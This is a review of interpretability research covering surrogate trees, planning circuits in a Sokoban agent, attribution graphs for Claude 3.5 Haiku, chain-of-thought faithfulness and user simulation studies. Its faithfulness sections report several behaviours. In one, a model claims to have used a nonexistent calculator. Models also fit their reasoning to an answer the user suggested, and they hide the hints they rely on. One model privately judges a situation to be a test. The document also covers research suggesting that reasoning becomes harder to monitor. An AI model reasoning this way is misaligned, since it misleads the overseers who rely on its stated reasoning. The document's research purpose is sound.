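*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a convolutional network to compress an Atari game's screen into 16 numbers, or features, and a decision tree to choose the action from them. The trees scored almost the same as the original agents in Ms. Pacman, and 98.9% and 102.7% as much as two agents in the chase game RoadRunner. In one example from Ms. Pacman, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, feature 7 (0) is below 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08. A person can check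 these three comparisons in seconds but still not know what the agent is reacting to, because nobody has worked out what the 16 features mean.

ReShap is a form of behaviour cloning because it learns only from states that the original agent visits, and its errors build up in the spacecraft-landing task. A linear copy of one agent made small mistakes at each step until the lander crashed. For another agent, a tree chose the same action in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the reward, while a logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned almost twice as much as the original agent. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants a readable replacement, but someone who wants to understand the original agent learns little from a copy that performs much better.

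### Future moves in a Sokoban agent's activations

A tree that matches an agent's moves does not show whether the agent plans ahead. Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly in Sokoban, a puzzle game where an agent must push four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent, DRC, is a convolutional version of an LSTM with about 1.3 million parameters. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure, but it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before the first move. This could be planning, or habits that happen to work better with more computation.

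Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with linear probes. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probe received the 32 activations at that position in one layer, written g, and computed

score of class k = wₖ · g

for five classes: the next box on this square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network must have computed much of the answer itself. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each pass through the network.

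Successful probes show that the activations contain information about future moves, but the network might not use it. To test this, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does. Bush's group built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to those at the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. When they added random vectors of similar size instead, the agent took the long route in at most about a third of cases.

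*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on standard puzzles. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended in only 49% of cases on average, but in 83% if any one of the other directions counted as a success. The agent often did not make a push that would have ruined the puzzle.

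The researchers also used their probes to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. At the start of such a circle, its plan was worse than usual and improved faster than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, these agents often did so instead of circling. Most of the circles give the network time to finish its plan, even though they look like a mistake to someone watching.

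### Reading the plan without a probe

In later work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were not needed. The network's hidden state consists of 96 channels, each with one activation for every square of the board. They inspected all of them by hand:

| Type of channel | Number | What a high activation means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will go in a certain direction |
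| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in a certain direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three types, 59 channels in all, hold the plan. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the plan can include two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

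The researchers then examined the weights between channels to see how the plan arises. Suppose that a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is square 7, so the agent has to push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. In simplified form, the "box right" channel develops like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one pass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
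| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Weights that respond to the picture activate the squares next to the box and the target. One set of weights then copies each activation to the next square on the right, and another copies it to the left, until the two paths meet. Negative contributions at the target and behind the box keep the path from growing too far. Weaker weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so the path turns mainly when it cannot go straight.

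The same weights also correct mistakes. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation that spreads back along the path and erases it, so another path can replace it. When the researchers made these negative values positive in one puzzle, the plan went straight through the wall. If there are two complete paths, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the stronger path remains.

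This account revises a 2024 finding by Taufeeque and colleagues, who could not find a value for each plan and so concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans. The later work shows competing paths side by side in the network and the weights that determine which one is selected. Activation is only loosely like a value. The agent normally takes the shorter route, but when the researchers started it off with two half-finished paths, each two squares from completion, it chose the one that was 13 squares long over the one that was 7. The network apparently selects the path that connects more strongly or sooner. In ordinary play that is usually the shorter one, so a person who had only watched the agent would have wrongly described how it chooses.

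### How far the Sokoban account has been tested

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what certain channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

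They also changed activations directly to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels and 99.7% for four of the next-action channels, but only 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. By the same lenient standard, which accepts any of the alternative actions, interventions using the probes had worked in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The researchers think the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

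A further test used the account to fix the agent's failure on large boards. The agent learned on boards of 10 × 10 squares, and on much larger ones its plans fade before the two ends meet. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 raised the size of the largest zigzag puzzles it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25 squares. A factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic on a 40 × 40 board.

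Four other networks, trained from different random starts, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension weights, and most of them clearly showed the mutual suppression. This check relied on automatic labels that agreed only moderately well with the labels made by hand. It also compared the networks' structure without repeating the erasure tests.

Even in the main network, 21 channels remain unlabelled, and the researchers do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, makes it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. The plan is unusually easy to find in this network because the channels have the same layout as the board. Bush's group found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but nobody has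 traced the weights of those agents in similar detail.

The work shows that DRC's activations contain plans, something Chung's group had to leave open when they used those activations to predict its moves. Someone who knows which channels to read can see where the agent plans to push each box without doing any of the network's arithmetic.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

In Sokoban the researchers knew what to look for, because a plan has to consist of moves. A stronger player may use ideas that people have no name for. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes on its network to look for human chess concepts, such as material balance, king safety and checkmate threats. They could read many of these from the activations, and material became important to the network earlier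 in training than subtler ideas such as king safety. They probed the network but did not intervene on it, so their results show what information it contains but not how it chooses a move.

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that were not already part of human chess. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line to another, and looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred line scored higher. They discarded concepts that were too similar to those in human games, and any they could not teach to a weaker version of the network by training it on example positions.

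Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's lines for those positions, all four did better on new positions based on the same concepts. With so few players, the result is preliminary, and practice on difficult positions may account for some of the improvement. The players also learned from examples rather than from descriptions of the concepts, so they could have become better at finding AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain the concepts behind them.

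## Large language models: billions of parameters and self-written explanations

Grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero only by studying examples of its play, because it outputs moves without explaining them. A large language model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. To check the explanation, researchers have to look inside the model or test what changes the answer.

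### From a text to the next token

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to them. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. The other layers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately and work like much larger versions of the exclusive-or network.

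At each position, an attention layer computes a score s for that position and every earlier one, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ).

Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt". The layer can give "Sally" a high score because it followed the first "Aunt". If "Sally" scores 2 and two other words score 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the information the layer copies comes from "Sally".

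After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because each new token becomes part of the input, the mistakes of a person simulating the model carry forward, as they do with a recurrent network.

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token of existing texts. They now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a correct solution to a problem may earn the reward. The resulting model combines the difficulties of the other models: computing one token of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take a person some 58,000 working years of arithmetic, the internal features have no labels, each step depends on the earlier ones, and the reward doesn't determine how the model earns it.

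### Replacing layers with labelled features

Because of superposition, researchers also use sparse autoencoders on language models to split a layer's activations into features that people can label. But a list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use a variant called a transcoder, which reads the input of an MLP layer and imitates its output. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

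imitated output of layer n = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ.

Here aₖ lists the activations of the features at layer k, and Wₖₙ is the table of weights that connects them to layer n. Training rewards close imitation with few active features.

The replacement model is the original with these features in place of its MLP layers. For a small 18-layer model, a replacement model with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence.

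Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features missed, and copy the attention weights from the original model. The output is identical to the original model's by construction, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is good.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is its source's activation times a weight, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the nonlinearity. Suppose a "rabbit" feature has a total input of 2, of which 1 comes from a rhyme feature, 0.6 from an animal feature and 0.4 from an error node. The two features then account for 80% of the input, and the 20% from the error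 node is unexplained.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph suggested that the model planned the rhyme before starting the second line, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the last word and also to the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

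To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, which then wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. Changing the features worked only at the line break. As with the Sokoban agent's path channels, someone who reads the right features can see several steps ahead where the output is heading. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

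Graphs can also show several routes to one answer. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changes the answer to Sacramento. The model also uses a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so describing it as only reasoning or only remembering would be incomplete.

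### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs leave some of the computation unexplained, in the error nodes. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, features supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because errors enter at every stage. A person also has to shorten the graph to read it, which makes it less complete. For one made-up acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. A small surrogate tree is likewise easier to read than the forest it approximates but less faithful to it.

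The method also takes the attention weights as given. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows information flowing from "Sally" to the output but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap when they asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something has switched a feature off.

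Even a complete attribution graph would not let anyone simulate the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits up a model's parameters instead of its activations, points out that nobody can compute the output from such a graph alone. The graph's arrows record how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the rule that connects them. The paper's own method still produces attribution graphs, and the paper leaves full computational graphs to future work.

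A trained person takes one to two hours to read an attribution graph, not counting the experiments to confirm the reading. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling, but so far only for one model and a few simple tasks.

### Doubts about sparse features

All of this depends on the features and their labels. People usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that such labels are often broad summaries that can't be used to work out what would change if the feature were off. Ameisen's group had this problem even in arithmetic, where they could test every case. They had used text examples to label one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

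Features can also be narrower than the idea a person has in mind. The same group wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders tended to split ideas more finely.

A more basic worry is that a second training run may find different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces much of this to a few enormous activations. In some models, these put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction perfectly but misses a third of everything else still accounts for about 99.97% of the variation, so it scores very well on the usual measure. Each run also represents the direction with different features, which then rank as the most important. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a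 second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features common to two runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Much of the instability therefore came from a correctable fault. But agreement between runs does not show that the features are the model's own units, because both runs rely on the same assumptions.

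Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single units in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Units chosen by their behaviour, without further training, steered models about as well as trained methods did. These units also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

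Two of the laboratories that did most to develop these methods have lowered their ambitions. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks (cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) and gave the work lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) described the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand networks completely, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that its priorities had shifted substantially towards present-day safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

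### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Asking the model how it got an answer takes much less work than tracing a graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two for the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed one route that estimated the total as near 92 and another that used a memorised fact, that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they led to 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

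People learn that method at school, and the model's training texts presumably contain many descriptions of it. The model learned to describe addition by imitating such texts, but learned to add through a separate adjustment of its parameters, so its description need not match how it adds. Lipton's example of an agent whose explanations came from a second model has the same weakness, but here one network produces both the answer and the explanation.

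Models may still have some access to their own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern of a known concept into a model and prompted the model to report anything it detected. In some scenarios, the model reported an inserted concept and named it correctly. Because the researcher chose the concept, a correct answer cannot be just a plausible story, but naming an inserted concept falls far short of accurately explaining a calculation.

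The reasoning a language model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, may be part of the computation that produces the answer, because the model takes its earlier tokens as input when it generates later ones. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning was faithful and two in which it was not. In the faithful case, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as it wrote. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. In the first of these, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was apparently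 guessing, though the graph could have missed something. In the second, it had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5, and it then gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit, but it stayed correct when they did the same in the square-root problem.

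### Planting a hint

Most experiments on faithfulness don't look inside the model. They plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these acknowledge the hint's influence.

If 30 answers out of 100 switch and 18 of those acknowledge the hint, the rate is 60%. Some answers may switch by chance, so even a faithful model could score below 100%.

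Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran such a test on multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, described the hint's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The two other reasoning models they tested also did much better than every non-reasoning model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

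Other tests give lower rates. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), in a review of earlier work, stresses that faithfulness varies with the task and the form of the reasoning, so a single rate cannot describe a model.

Even a tentative hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) appended a sentence in which the user names the correct answer but admits to being unsure. The researchers looked for cases in which the model was wrong without this sentence, right with it, and silent about it. They discarded only three cases because the reasoning acknowledged the suggestion. In the cases they kept, a reader sees steps leading to a correct answer and has no reason to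 suspect that the answer came first.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's stated reasoning less faithful if it rewards a shortcut. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time, so it could reach about 75% accuracy by copying them. During training, the model became much more likely to follow wrong hints, but it rarely mentioned them. Several modified training procedures made its reasoning more faithful. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with this, because that model saw the hints only in the test and could not learn that following them would be rewarded.

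Planted hints test for only one kind of omission, so a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and gave an argument for each answer. If a model applied the same method to both questions, at least one of its arguments cannot be the real reason for its answer.

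### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Another test changes the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. A researcher changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the altered step. An answer of 408 means it either corrected the error or got the result without using that step.

Such tests, and others that cut the reasoning short, give mixed results. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier problems it can be unfaithful, with the model still writing out reasoning long after its answer is fixed. The same paper cites an argument that written reasoning is better seen as a store of intermediate results than as a message to a reader. On that view, the 68 can affect the answer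 even if the surrounding sentences do not describe how the model uses it.

If written reasoning stays faithful because models need it to solve problems, it may be less faithful in models that need it less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's study of two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Lindsey's update on Anthropic's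 priorities includes two findings about the latest models that fit this forecast. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers are trying to translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. When used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model classified a situation as a test but did not write this in its output. The researchers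 confirmed these findings with other methods.

A description can score well if it carries information, whether or not it is true. One that mentions a test and adds a false detail could still allow a good reconstruction, so each description, like a heat map, needs a separate check for accuracy.

Another technique, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it in October by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. The concepts it finds matter for multi-step problems, but Anthropic reports that a language model does most things without them, such as recalling simple facor using correct grammar. When researchers blocked these concepts, Claude could still hold a normal conversation.

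## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do

An explanation can match a model closely without people learning anything from it. Simulation tests therefore measure whether people predict a model's outputs better after seeing explanations than without them.

### How a simulation test works

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

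For example, a participant might be shown that the loan forest predicts repayment for the applicant who earns 35 and owes 5, along with the Shapley scores, and then be asked to predict the output if the income were 25. Income's near-zero score could lead them to answer "repayment" again, which is wrong, so someone who had not seen the scores might have done better.

In a test of whether explanations help people predict a model's output, the explanation must not reveal that output. LIME's explanations, for instance, include an estimate of the output, so anyone who sees one for a test case can read off the answer. To avoid this, researchers can show explanations only while people study examples, and then test them on new cases without explanations. They can also use a counterfactual test, in which people see an explanation of the original input and predict the output for an altered one.

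Predicting a model also differs from doing its task well. If a network labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, someone who knows dogs will say "husky" and mispredict the model. When a model is right in 90% of test cases, someone who always gives the correct label scores 90% without having learned anything about the model. Researchers therefore often choose cases so that the model is wrong in half of them, which lowers this person's score to 50%.

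Measuring people's trust in a model is also a poor substitute for measuring how well they can predict it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on a system's decisions whether or not the decisions were right.

### Text and tabular data

For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions of what two models would output. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again.

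The researchers compared LIME with three other methods. Anchor gives a few conditions under which the model's prediction rarely changes. The prototype method shows the most similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed after they saw explanations. It groups the same predictions first by data and then by type of test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

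| Explanation | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only two of the 20 changes are significant, and chance would produce about one if no explanation had any effect. The estimates are also imprecise. LIME's gain on the income data could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and some of the methods with no significant effect may have helped. Students always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for part of any gain.

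An accurate explanation may not help people predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one case, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the only condition. The altered review had "teary" instead, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and gave students no basis for a prediction. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers about this review were right.

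Students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the income data, the combined explanation got the second-highest rating, 5.10, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly.

### Heat maps and prototypes for images

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger forward test with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw only one type of heat map or none, which removes the practice effect. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new ones without heat maps. A control group saw maps unrelated to the network, to check whether seeing any map made people pay more attention.

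Each of the three tasks used a different network. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another distinguished two families of leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and occlusion covers parts of it to see how the output changes.

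| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82%. Its maps highlighted the background, and people who noticed this could apply a simple rule. For the foxes, no map helped. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because heat maps show where to look but not what to look for. If the maps highlight the ears of both species, a viewer still has to guess whether their shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

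Standard fidelity measures did not predict which maps would help people, and some of the maps with the highest fidelity scores were among the least useful.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods in 19 small online studies with 950 people, using images of birds and everyday objects. Participants could look at the explanations while they answered. In one task, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions about birds and 67% of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, they accepted 54% to 63% of the wrong predictions about birds.

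The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. However, the study had no group without explanations, so people may have believed the wrong predictions because they expected a computer to be right. Either way, the explanations did little to expose errors.

In a second task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species, without the names, and had to pick the one that the network had predicted. They were right 69% of the time when the network's prediction was correct and 54% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The maps therefore gave people some information about the network's choice. But when the network was wrong and people had to pick the correct species, they were right only 26% of the time.

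Kim and colleagues also tested networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, the design that Rudin proposes as an interpretable alternative. One of these networks arranges its comparisons in a tree of 511 tests. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the researchers asked people to work through only the last two tests. People chose the correct species from four options 34% of the time, although they answered 87% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. They understood the tree but not its comparisons, and their ratings of how alike two image parts looked correlated at only 0.06 with the network's.

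*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the networks' similarity values and sorted the comparisons by class, although many such networks don't reach decisions that way. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the simplified display.

### Describing a game-playing agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 students with no background in AI. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which of four objects it would attack. Afterwards, one group saw heat maps, another saw bars that split the expected reward into components, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

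At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But they were not consistently better at predicting the agent's decisions, and no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. One student with both found it "confusing all around", while a student without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

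The agent's choice sometimes went against most people's intuition. When it attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened its allies, 77% of the students predicted wrongly. Of the 19 who predicted correctly, 68% had seen the reward bars, so the bars may have helped in this case. An average over all 14 decisions would not show these differences.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) likewise found that heat maps highlighting whole objects were only as helpful as plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do.

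### Explanations that are partly wrong

User studies of explanations have had mixed results. *AIDE* (2024) summarises a review by Rong and colleagues, in which heat maps, counterfactuals and importance scores improved measured understanding. Baer and colleagues cite other studies in which some formats had no benefit or made people's predictions worse. Most comparisons use methods that differ in appearance, complexity and fidelity, so it is hard to tell which of these matters.

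Baer's group therefore varied only how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained an added peak or valley that was hard to distinguish from the random ups and downs. A heat map marked its position but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so the map could not reveal the answer. For some participants, the researchers shifted the map so that it only partly covered the correct stretch of the line. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 new lines.

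| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large errors in the explanations clearly made people's predictions worse, but the difference between maps that were 100% and 85% correct could be due to chance. Even with fully correct maps, many people did little better than guessing, while others did very well. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, so people with faulty maps could not reliably tell how badly they were doing.

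### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Researchers now run counterfactual tests with the explanations that language models write for their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related questions, first without its explanations and then with them. If the original question was "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", the related one might be "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

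With explanations, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. The explanations raised people's average confidence in their predictions more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants' comments suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Other explanations misled them. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

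Other studies use language models as the predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one type of case, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and five other models then predicted its judgement of a patient who differed in one or two respects. The researchers measured

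(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

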